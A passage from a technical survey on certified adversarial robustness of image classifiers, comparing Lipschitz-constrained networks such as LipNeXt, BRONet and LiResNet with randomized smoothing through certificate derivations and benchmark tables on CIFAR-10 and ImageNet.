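Because the layers run at such different speeds, Prach and colleagues compared them at equal training time instead of equal numbers of epochs. They trained networks of 1.5 million to 100 million parameters for 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 graphics card. A slower layer therefore gets fewer epochs, a disadvantage that comparisons with a fixed number of epochs don't show.

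Iterative algorithms can also put the certificate at risk. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, found that LOT's Newton steps can fail to produce an orthogonal layer even in 64-bit arithmetic, for instance with a common random initialization. SOC layers can exceed a Lipschitz constant of 1 because they compute only the first terms of an infinite series.

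Their own layer, BRO, needs no iteration. It starts from an unconstrained matrix V with fewer columns than rows and computes

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

W reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. This preserves the vector's length, so W is orthogonal. The only matrix to invert is VᵀV, which is small when V has few columns. For convolutions, BRO still needs a Fourier transform and a separate matrix for each frequency.

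Hu and colleagues compared training speeds on ImageNet using a machine with eight H100 GPUs. They trained the largest model on two such machines and converted its time to the equivalent for one.

| Network | Parameters | How it controls the Lipschitz constant | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | power iteration and a penalty | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | orthogonal convolutions by Fourier transform | 10.5 |
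| LipNeXt | 1 billion | orthogonal matrices, updated directly | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | orthogonal matrices, updated directly | 17.8 |

The smaller LipNeXt has almost twelve times as many parameters as BRONet, but each training epoch takes less time. It mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels one position sideways, up or down, which requires no multiplication. Its matrices start orthogonal, and each update multiplies them by a nearly orthogonal matrix, which requires at most five extra matrix multiplications.

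Part of the speed difference comes from the number format. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, which H100 cards process especially fast. LiResNet occasionally overflowed in that format and had to use float32, and BRONet's complex-number arithmetic takes about as much compute as float64. The table therefore compares complete training systems and does not isolate the speed of the layers.

### Randomized smoothing as a Lipschitz certificate

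The certificate from randomized smoothing also divides a margin by a Lipschitz constant. Let σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to copies of the input x, and let p(x) be the probability that the original network, or base network, returns a particular class for a noisy copy.

The probabilities themselves are not the best scores to use. A better score is Φ⁻¹(p(x)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. It equals 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. Three steps show that this score has Lipschitz constant 1/σ:

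1. Move x slightly in some direction, and let z be the noise component in that direction, in units of σ. The probability p then changes at a rate of 1/σ times the average of z · a, where a is 1 if the base network predicts the class and 0 otherwise.
2. For a given p, this average is largest when the network predicts the class for exactly those noise samples with the largest z. The average then equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the height of the normal curve. So p changes at a rate of at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ.
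3. The function Φ⁻¹ has slope 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) at p. Multiplying the two rates gives at most 1/σ.

If p_A is the probability of the predicted class and p_B that of the runner-up, we can insert their scores into the formula for separate logit bounds. The two constants add up to 2/σ, so the certified radius is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the scores are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.25 · 2.56, or about 0.64.

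The proof assumes nothing about the base network, which may have a Lipschitz constant in the millions or no finite one. The noise alone guarantees the constant 1/σ, so smoothing works with any architecture, including transformers, whose attention layers lack a straightforward Lipschitz bound, as Hu and colleagues note. However, the certificate holds only for the smoothed classifier, and the base network on its own may still be easy to fool.

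Choosing σ involves a trade-off similar to the one for training radii. More noise lowers the Lipschitz constant but makes images harder to recognize, which reduces p_A.

### What sampling adds

A Lipschitz network outputs its margin directly. For a smoothed network, nobody can compute p_A exactly, so a program estimates it from votes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* describes the usual procedure, which draws a small sample to choose the class and a much larger one to count its votes. The program then converts the count to a lower bound on p_A with the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact confidence bound for proportions. If this bound is 0.5 or less, the program abstains. Otherwise it replaces p_B with 1 minus the bound, since no other class can have a higher probability, and the radius becomes σ · Φ⁻¹(lower bound).

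Suppose the true p_A is 0.9 and the votes split nine to one. At σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, 1,000 noisy passes certify a radius of about 0.55, and 100,000 certify about 0.63, close to the 0.64 given by the true p_A. The number of passes matters more for large radii. Even if all n votes agree, the lower bound on p_A is only α^(1/n), where α is the accepted probability of failure. The table shows the largest possible radius for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.1%.

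| Noisy passes, all for the same class | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

The last 90,000 passes increase the radius by only 0.3. A system that has to certify a radius of 0.5 can therefore use far fewer than 100,000 passes on images where nearly all the votes agree.

An α of 0.1% allows up to ten failures on average among 10,000 certificates. In each failure, the lower bound exceeds the true p_A and the radius is too large, though there may still be no adversarial example within it. Hu and colleagues consider this risk unacceptable for security-critical uses and add that reducing it requires many more samples. But the increase is modest. For the same radius, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million takes exactly twice as many passes when all votes agree,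 and roughly two and a half times as many when they split nine to one. Smoothing cannot eliminate failures, but the passes needed at ordinary confidence are a bigger obstacle than the passes needed to make failures very rare.

Standard smoothing takes 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image with 100,000 passes on an A100, according to the Laplace-bridged paper, so certifying all 50,000 validation images would take 71 days. Hu and colleagues note that most tests of smoothing therefore use at most 1,000 images. With that many, a certified accuracy of 35% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so small differences between smoothing methods are weak evidence that one is better.

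### Attempts to make smoothing cheaper

Some methods need fewer passes without weakening the proof. A 2024 method by Voráček uses confidence bounds that remain valid whenever sampling stops, so sampling can end as soon as the answer is clear. In the Laplace-bridged paper's comparison, it reduced the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. For networks trained with noise, certified accuracy changed by less than one point at every radius tested.

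Accelerated Smoothing, also from 2024, replaces the votes with vote counts predicted by a second network, and needs 0.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. It has no formal guarantee, because the second network can be wrong. Generating that network's training targets took 180 to 190 hours, so this method also moves most of its computation into preparation.

Laplace-bridged smoothing, from 2026, replaces the noisy passes with a calculation:

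1. Run the network once and compute how its last hidden features respond to small changes in the image.
2. Assume that the features respond linearly to the noise, and calculate the mean and spread of the resulting logits.
3. Approximate the distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of proportions.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the predicted class wins, and use the Clopper–Pearson bound and the smoothing formula as usual.

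Drawing from a Dirichlet distribution takes much less computation than running a network. The paper reports times of 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, the time for the compact network SqueezeNet fell from 690.9 seconds to 1.4 seconds.

The paper's argument doesn't establish its claim that the method preserves smoothing's formal guarantee. The Clopper–Pearson bound covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the real votes. The paper bounds this difference only for small logit variation and with an unspecified constant, and the certified radius doesn't account for it. The linear approximation is also meant for small noise, but on CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical L2 size of about 28, half the distance between an all-black and an all-white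 image.

In the paper's own results, direct sampling at σ = 0.5 gave a correct prediction with p_A above one half on only 8.4% of images for a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise. The Laplace-bridged method gave 85.4%, also for a network trained without noise. If the two networks are the same, both figures describe the same probabilities and cannot both be right. Direct sampling has a known error rate of at most 0.1% per image, so the approximation must be wrong for about three quarters of the images. The reported 75.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 1 is therefore not comparable to a real certified accuracy.

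### Certified accuracy at the same radius

Smoothing's extra computation can improve certified accuracy, depending on the dataset. In Leino and colleagues' 2021 comparison, smoothing and GloRo each led in two of four tests, although they write that smoothing typically beats GloRo. Smoothing certified more images on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 (64.2% to 58.4%) and on MNIST at 0.3. GloRo certified more on MNIST at 1.58 (62.8% to 59.1%) and on Tiny ImageNet at 36/255 (22.4% to 16.9%).

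A newer comparison on CIFAR-10 is harder because the two fields test at different radii. But certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so results at neighbouring radii still give limits. For example, a network that certifies 59.2% at 72/255 (about 0.282) certifies at least 59.2% at 0.25. The table uses this rule for the Lipschitz networks. The smoothing results come from the Laplace-bridged paper, and the last row is Prach and Lampert's smallest AOL network with a training radius of 4.

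| CIFAR-10 method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, trained with noise | 51.8% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| Smoothing, ensemble of networks | 60.1% | 48.4% | 29.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | at least 59.2% | at most 45.9% | – |
| LipNeXt, 512 million, with generated images | at least 68.6% | at most 55.8% | – |
| AOL, training radius 4 | at least 50.9% | at most 46.5% | 30.8% |

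Lipschitz networks are thus competitive with these forms of smoothing on CIFAR-10, even at a radius of 1 if they are trained for it. The table's comparison at 0.25 slightly favours Lipschitz networks, because all the smoothing results use σ = 0.5 and a lower noise level would suit that radius better. The largest LipNeXt was also trained on extra images.

Smoothing does better when a diffusion model removes the noise before classification. Diffusion models generate images by learning to remove Gaussian noise, the kind that smoothing adds. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, a 2022 paper by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, put such a model in front of a large pretrained classifier. On CIFAR-10 the combination certified about 79% of images at 0.25 and 66% at 0.5. The result at 0.5 is at least ten points higher than the largest LipNeXt's, but the classifier was trained on a much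 larger image collection than CIFAR-10.

On ImageNet, smoothing leads by a wide margin at a radius of 1.

| ImageNet method | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing, trained with noise | 56.5% | 34.6% |
| Smoothing, ensemble of networks | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | – | about 54% |

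A likely explanation for the lead is that smoothing can use any classifier that tolerates noise, while every layer of a Lipschitz network has to satisfy the constraint. Model size doesn't explain it, since the denoiser and classifier together have roughly 860 million parameters, less than half as many as LipNeXt. Data explains part of it, since that classifier was again pretrained on a larger collection, but ordinary smoothing is also 12 points ahead. The large radius isn't the only reason either, since LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at 36/255, whereas ordinary smoothing certifies 52.7% at the larger radius of 0.25.

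The smoothing comparison in the Laplace-bridged paper also includes UCAN, a 2025 method that reports 74.0% on CIFAR-10 and 50.1% on ImageNet at a radius of 1. UCAN uses asymmetric noise. When the noise level varies between pixels, the certified region is an ellipsoid instead of a ball, so a single radius may not mean the same thing as in the tables above.

### Choosing a method

A Lipschitz network is the natural choice for real-time certification. A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, standard smoothing with a 110-layer residual network took 91.8 seconds per image, or about 0.9 milliseconds for each of its 100,000 passes. A Lipschitz network of similar size would probably fit within the 33-millisecond limit, even if its layers took several times as long. The user has to accept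 lower accuracy on complex images, and the certificates are useful only if the training radius suits the application.

Smoothing is a better choice for an existing model that can't be retrained. The model's product bound will usually be far too large for a Lipschitz certificate, as it was for AlexNet. Smoothing alone rarely works either. Without noise training, the standard method had a certified accuracy at radius zero of 8.4% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. Adding a denoiser in front of the model can solve this without changing the model's weights. The system must then add noise, denoise and vote to make each prediction, because the certificate does not cover the original model on its own. This suits decisions that can wait seconds or minutes, such as checking a small number of medical images.

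Bound propagation and complete verification work best on a small network with a fixed specification, such as a controller with a few dozen inputs that must give the same answer for every sensor error up to a stated limit. The engineers may need to check only a fixed list of cases before release, so an hour per case can be acceptable. A complete verifier either proves the property or returns an input that violates it, which shows the engineers what to fix. A failed Lipschitz certificate or an abstention by a smoothed classifier provides no such input. Bound propagation also handles limits that differ from one input to the next, and most of the recent certified training for L∞ limits is based on it.

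## Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and its price in clean accuracy

Lipschitz certificates take almost no time to compute, so low accuracy is the main obstacle to using them. At a radius of 36/255, the best Lipschitz network trained only on CIFAR-10's own images certifies 73% of the test set, up from about 63% in 2021. On ImageNet the best figure is 41%. Most of the progress came from better architectures, generated training images and larger models, and much less came from the choice of 1-Lipschitz layer.

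### The CIFAR-10 record since 2021

The table covers networks trained without extra data. Most figures come from a comparison in the LipNeXt paper by Hu and colleagues, and the first LiResNet row comes from the LiResNet paper. CPL and SLL are residual layers with a built-in activation function.

| Year | Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
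| 2021 | Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| 2021 | SOC | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| 2022 | LOT | 18 million | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% |
| 2022 | CPL | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| 2022 | AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| 2023 | SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| 2023 | LiResNet | 49 million | 81.3% | 66.9% | – | – |
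| 2023 | LiResNet with dense layers | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| 2025 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

Certified accuracy has improved less at larger radii. At 36/255, the record rose by almost nine points between 2022 and 2026. At 72/255, it rose by less than three, from AOL's 56.4% to LipNeXt's 59.2%. At 108/255, it did not rise, because AOL and SLL are still ahead of both LipNeXt models. The LipNeXt paper names AOL as the only exception to its lead, but its table also shows SLL ahead, at 47.1%.

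SLL's lead may be larger than that. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) lists the same SLL network with the same clean accuracy but higher certified accuracies of 65.8%, 58.4% and 51.3%. The two sets of figures cannot both be right. If the higher set is correct, SLL would hold the record at 108/255.

AOL and SLL have 8 to 13 points less clean accuracy than the LipNeXt models. The experiments with offsets and temperatures showed that a network can gain certified accuracy at large radii by giving up clean accuracy, so a higher score in one column is weak evidence of a better design.

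### LiResNet and the problem of depth

Before 2023, deeper Lipschitz networks were often no better than shallow ones. Ordinary deep networks rely on residual blocks, which compute x + g(x), where g is a small network of two or three layers. If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K. This bound is exact only if x and g(x) change in the same direction. For example, if g(x) = −x/2, the block halves every difference between inputs, but the bound is 1.5, three times too large. These errors multiply across blocks, so if each block's bound is 10% too large, the bound for 12 blocks is more than three times too large.

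LiResNet, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces g with a single convolution and moves the activation function outside the block. The block then computes x + Conv(x), which is one linear operation, so power iteration can estimate its spectral norm directly. The shortcut still helps gradients pass through many blocks during training. The table compares the certified accuracy of three 256-channel designs, all trained with the EMMA loss, on CIFAR-10 at 36/255.

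| Blocks | Plain convolutions | Ordinary residual blocks | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | did not converge | 60.1% | 66.6% |

LiResNet was the only design that improved with depth, though its last six blocks added just 0.3 points. In the *Recipe* paper, Hu and colleagues report that adding more than about a dozen blocks or 512 channels brings diminishing returns, even though the network at that size still cannot overfit CIFAR-10's training set. They looked for other ways to add capacity and measured each change in turn. Every row below uses some generated training images.

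| Network | Certified at 36/255, CIFAR-10 | Certified at 36/255, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| + 8 dense layers near the output | 73.4% | 43.6% |
| + orthogonal weights in the layer that flattens the image features | 74.5% | 44.9% |
| + orthogonal residual weights in the 8 dense layers | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| + more and better generated images | 78.1% | 50.1% |

Dense layers connect every input to every output, so they add millions of parameters for little computation. Adding them brought the largest gain of any architectural change here, although the extra parameters can cause overfitting in ordinary training. Doubling the number of dense layers to 16 added only another 0.3 points on CIFAR-10.

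The orthogonal layers start from an unconstrained matrix V and set A = I + V. The Cholesky decomposition finds a triangular matrix L with LLᵀ = AAᵀ, and the layer uses W = L⁻¹A. Then WWᵀ = L⁻¹LLᵀ(L⁻¹)ᵀ = I, so W is orthogonal. An epoch with these layers took 32 seconds, compared with 38 for Cayley layers and 51 for the matrix exponential.

### BRONet and LipNeXt

BRONet combines the orthogonal BRO convolutions and the logit-annealing loss described earlier. LipNeXt drops convolutions altogether. Each of its blocks performs five steps:

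1. Add a learned number for each position in the image.
2. Multiply the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift a quarter of the channels by one position, divided equally among the four directions.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ and then by a second orthogonal matrix, and add a constant to each channel.
5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leave the rest unchanged.

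The first four steps preserve the distance between any two inputs, and the fifth never increases it. The block is therefore 1-Lipschitz as long as its matrices are exactly orthogonal.

The shift in step 3 replaces a filter that combines neighbouring pixels within a channel. Such filters rarely preserve distances. For example, a filter that adds 0.6 times a pixel to 0.8 times its neighbour preserves the length of an image with one bright pixel, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, but multiplies a uniform image by 1.4. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter acting on one channel preserves all distances only if it has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign. The proof assumes that pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge.

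Step 5 generalizes MaxMin. The larger of two numbers a and b is (a + b + |a − b|)/2, and the smaller is (a + b − |a − b|)/2. So MaxMin is equivalent to rotating each pair of channels, taking the absolute value of one of the two results, and rotating back.

The 256-million-parameter model certifies 73.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255. It certifies 53.6% without the shifts and 67.4% when every channel is shifted. The other choices matter much less. Certified accuracy is 72.7% with MaxMin, 72.4% without averaging over recent updates, 72.3% without restoring exact orthogonality after each epoch, and 72.1% without the learned numbers for each position.

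Differences of this size are reason for caution. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, found that a different random seed or learning-rate schedule can change certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. But each removal also lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-100, which counts in LipNeXt's favour.

The fairest comparison with BRONet uses the 64-million-parameter LipNeXt, which is slightly smaller than BRONet. Their clean accuracies are almost equal, and LipNeXt leads in certified accuracy by 0.6 points at radius 36/255, 2.0 at 72/255 and 3.4 at 108/255. The first difference could be noise. The other two are probably real, but they may come partly from the loss, since LipNeXt uses EMMA.

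### How much the layers matter

Most papers before 2023 introduced a new layer together with a new architecture, so their results do not show what the layer contributed. Lai and colleagues used the same generated data to train networks with seven ways of controlling the Lipschitz constant. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, as listed by Hu and colleagues, followed by the two LipNeXt models.

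| Method | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 59 million | 85.7% | 76.4% | 65.1% | 52.2% |
| Cholesky | 68 million | 85.4% | 76.6% | 65.7% | 53.3% |
| SLL | 83 million | 85.6% | 76.8% | 66.0% | 53.3% |
| Cayley | 68 million | 86.7% | 77.7% | 66.9% | 54.3% |
| Penalty on the bound, as in LiResNet | 83 million | 86.7% | 78.1% | 67.0% | 54.2% |
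| SOC | 83 million | 86.6% | 78.2% | 67.0% | 54.1% |
| BRO | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The seven older methods lie within 1.9 points of each other at 36/255. Changes in architecture, data and training made about eight times as much difference for Cayley layers, which went from 61.4% in the 2021 network to 77.7% here.

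The *Recipe* paper makes a narrower comparison, changing only the dense layers. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 75.4% with AOL to 78.1% with Cholesky or matrix-exponential layers. Exactly orthogonal layers did best, but an ordinary dense layer with a penalty on its norm reached 77.0%.

An earlier result seems to conflict with this. In 2023, Hu and colleagues put SLL layers into the LiResNet architecture and got a certified accuracy of only 59.5%, compared with LiResNet's 66.9%. In the table above, SLL and LiResNet's method differ by just 1.3 points, so the earlier gap may have had more to do with how well the training settings suited SLL than with the layer itself.

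### Generated training images

Diffusion models can enlarge a training set without new photographs. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) first showed large gains for adversarial training, using generators trained only on the original training images. They found that even unrealistic images drawn from random noise could help.

Generated images also help certified training. They raised the first LiResNet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 66.9% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.3% to 41.5% on CIFAR-100. The effect was much larger with the dense layers and a better generator. The table shows how the mix of real and generated images in each training batch changed Hu and colleagues' results at 36/255.

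| Real : generated | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only real | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| 1 : 1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| 1 : 2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| 1 : 3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| Only generated | 75.4% | 47.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the best mix added almost nine points to an unchanged network, more than all the architectural changes in the *Recipe* paper combined. A network trained only on generated images also did better than one trained only on the real images, even though the generator had been trained on those real images.

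These results rely indirectly on some external data, although they are often described as using none. Hu and colleagues used a classifier pretrained on 940 million other images to discard the 20% of generated images that seemed least likely to match their labels. This filter added only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100, so little of the gain comes from outside information. LipNeXt uses the same generated images.

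Adding more generated images eventually stops helping. Altstidl and colleagues trained LOT networks and LiResNets with one, five or ten million generated images. Each epoch used 50,000 images, 70% of them generated. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 for the largest network of each kind.

| Network | Epochs | No generated images | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
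| LOT | 200 | 64.5% | 67.3% | 67.5% | 67.6% |
| LOT | 600 | 64.4% | 68.9% | 69.1% | 69.0% |
| LiResNet | 800 | 65.1% | 67.0% | 66.8% | 67.1% |
| LiResNet | 2,400 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% | 68.1% |

The first million generated images added two to five points, and the next nine million added almost nothing. Longer training helped only when the training data included generated images. Repeating these images evidently did little harm. Training for 600 epochs draws generated images 21 million times, so each one is used about 21 times if there are a million and about twice if there are ten million.

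Prach and Lampert found a much steadier return in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. According to Brau and colleagues, they found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% certified accuracy. If that means percentage points, going from one to ten million images would add roughly 15 points. In Altstidl and colleagues' table, the same increase in generated images added at most 0.3 points, so the rule does not hold for every way of adding images. A likely reason is that a generator trained on 50,000 photographs can provide only limited information about the classes, however many images it produces.

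Brau and colleagues also write that certified accuracy rises steadily with the number of generated images, citing a 2024 version of Altstidl and colleagues' work, but the 2023 figures above do not show this.

Generated data also helps under L∞. Altstidl and colleagues raised SortNet's certified accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 to 41.8%, about 1.5 percentage points above its published result. SortNet normally uses dropout, which randomly omits values during training to limit overfitting. Removing dropout lowered certified accuracy from 39.7% to 37.4% when training used no generated images, but raised it slightly when training included them.

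### Larger models

On CIFAR-10, the larger LipNeXt has lower certified accuracy than the smaller one at large radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting caused by the small dataset. Dataset size doesn't seem to fully explain this, because CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images and the larger model did better there at all three radii (44.1%, 31.9% and 22.2%, compared with 41.3%, 30.5% and 21.8%). Perhaps the larger model is less able to memorize the CIFAR-100 training set because the task is harder.

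Robust overfitting usually means that robust accuracy on new images falls late in training. Altstidl and colleagues looked for this drop and found that final certified accuracy was always within half a percentage point of its peak. They tested smaller networks than LipNeXt, so the two accounts are compatible.

Increasing model size again helped most where little margin is needed. With generated images, doubling LipNeXt to 512 million parameters raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.5 points and certified accuracy by 2.5 points at radius 36/255, but by less than one point at each larger radius.

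One of the large model's CIFAR-100 results looks irregular. The model's accuracy falls by 8.4 points between clean images and a radius of 36/255, from 63.6% to 55.2%, and then by 16.0 points to 39.2% at 72/255. For the 256-million-parameter model, the two drops are 10.9 and 12.7 points. Such a pattern is possible but worth checking with a second training run. As of October 2026, there appears to be no independent reproduction of LipNeXt and no later Lipschitz network with better results on these benchmarks.

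### ImageNet

LiResNet was the first network with deterministic certificates on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues explain that earlier designs with orthogonal convolutions did not easily fit into memory with 224 × 224-pixel images. The table shows the results since then. Where a network has figures at both radii, they come from separate models, each trained for one radius.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
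|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LiResNet with dense layers | 83 million | yes | 49.0% | 38.3% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The parameter counts come from the LipNeXt paper. LiResNet's own paper gives 86 million for its ImageNet model.

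At 36/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 3.6 points higher than that of BRONet trained without generated images. The lead shrinks to 0.5 points when BRONet is trained with them, although LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters. Against that version of BRONet, LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher. Nobody has reported a LipNeXt trained on generated ImageNet images, so it is unknown whether the gains from LipNeXt and from generated images add up.

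At a radius of 1, LipNeXt more than doubled LiResNet's clean accuracy and added eight points of certified accuracy. Some of this gain may come from the loss settings. LiResNet certified 76% of the images it classified correctly, compared with 55% for LipNeXt and 52% for the AOL network with the best settings at this radius on CIFAR-10. This high ratio suggests that LiResNet was trained for a larger margin than it could reach, and a smaller training radius might have worked better.

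Hu and colleagues studied the effect of model size by training LipNeXt on 400 of ImageNet's classes at a radius of 1. In the rows below, the number of parameters doubles from one row to the next, and every model has 32 blocks.

| Width | Approximate parameters | Clean | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 128 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
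| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling added 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Adding depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy was 26.2% with 32 blocks, 26.9% with 64 and 26.8% with 128. With the total fixed at one billion parameters, 32 blocks did best, but every depth from 8 to 128 came within 1.4 points of it.

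On the full dataset, increasing LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points of certified accuracy at a radius of 1. Ordinary randomized smoothing is about 12 points ahead at that radius. If every further doubling added 1.3 points, LipNeXt would need more than a trillion parameters to catch up, so increasing its size is unlikely to be a practical solution on its own.

### The gap to unconstrained networks

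One reference point for clean accuracy is the classifier that Hu and colleagues used to filter generated images, a large pretrained network in which they trained only the last layer on each dataset. For ImageNet, the table uses the 75% clean accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50 in Serrurier and colleagues' experiments. The LipNeXt figures are the best for networks trained to certify at a radius of 36/255.

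| Dataset | Unconstrained network | LipNeXt | LipNeXt with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94% | 85.0% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86% | 57.4% | 63.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 82% | 45.5% | – |
| ImageNet | 75% | 57.0% | – |

Neither reference network is close to the best available, so the true gap is larger. Pretraining on 940 million images also gives the first network an advantage unrelated to the Lipschitz constraint. Even so, the drop in clean accuracy has clearly become small on CIFAR-10 with generated images but is still 18 points or more on the datasets with many classes. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, it is 34 points.

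### Why the gap remains

The Lipschitz constraint cannot by itself explain the lost accuracy, since a 1-Lipschitz network can in principle have any decision boundary. Serrurier and colleagues' 1-Lipschitz networks reached 70% on ImageNet when trained for only a tiny margin. The difficulty is combining accuracy with margin in a network of practical size. Hu and colleagues cite a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke (2021) that fitting data smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as just fitting them, where d is the number of input dimensions (3,072 for CIFAR-10 and about 150,000 for ImageNet). The theorem concerns idealized data, so these factors don't predict how large real networks must be, but LipNeXt's steady gains from width are consistent with the idea that robust networks need to be very large.

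The constraint also rules out some useful designs, such as transformer attention layers. Hu and colleagues tried Lipschitz substitutes for attention, but none matched LiResNet. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Poor optimization clearly held back earlier networks. Plain convolutional networks with 18 blocks failed to train, and changing only the form of the residual block added more than six points at 12 and 18 blocks. How much optimization limits current networks is less clear. LipNeXt's two stabilizing techniques each add less than a point on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, so further refinements of that kind may not add much.

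Researchers agree that more data helps but disagree about why. In the *Recipe* paper, Hu and colleagues argue that Lipschitz networks underfit and use much of their limited capacity on outliers and images near the decision boundary. They argue that generated images help because they are easier on average, and cite as evidence that training accuracy rises faster on them. Altstidl and colleagues found that the networks with the largest gap between training and test accuracy gained most from generated data, which suggests that the images mainly reduce overfitting.

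Both can be true of different networks. A small LiResNet may lack the capacity to fit its training set, while a SortNet without dropout had a 13-point gap between training and test accuracy. An underfitting network needs more capacity or easier images, whereas an overfitting one needs new information, which a generator trained on the same photographs can only partly supply.

The loss causes some of the gap by design, because training with a larger radius produces larger certificates but lowers clean accuracy. Altstidl and colleagues found that a considerable share of test images had certified radii well beyond the target, so a loss that damps large margins, such as logit annealing, might recover some accuracy.

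Part of the remaining gap may come from the labels, as with the highway images in EuroSAT. Hu and colleagues point out that ImageNet contains mislabelled images and many photographs with several objects. These problems should lower certified accuracy more than clean accuracy. They cannot explain most of the 18-point gap in clean accuracy, because the unconstrained ResNet-50 uses the same labels.

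No published experiment varies model size, data and loss together on ImageNet. For LipNeXt, the most informative next step may be to train on much more real data. Hu and colleagues leave training on large collections of captioned images to future work. If accuracy then rose sharply, data would be the main limit; otherwise, the limit would more likely come from the Lipschitz constraint and the difficulty of training under it.
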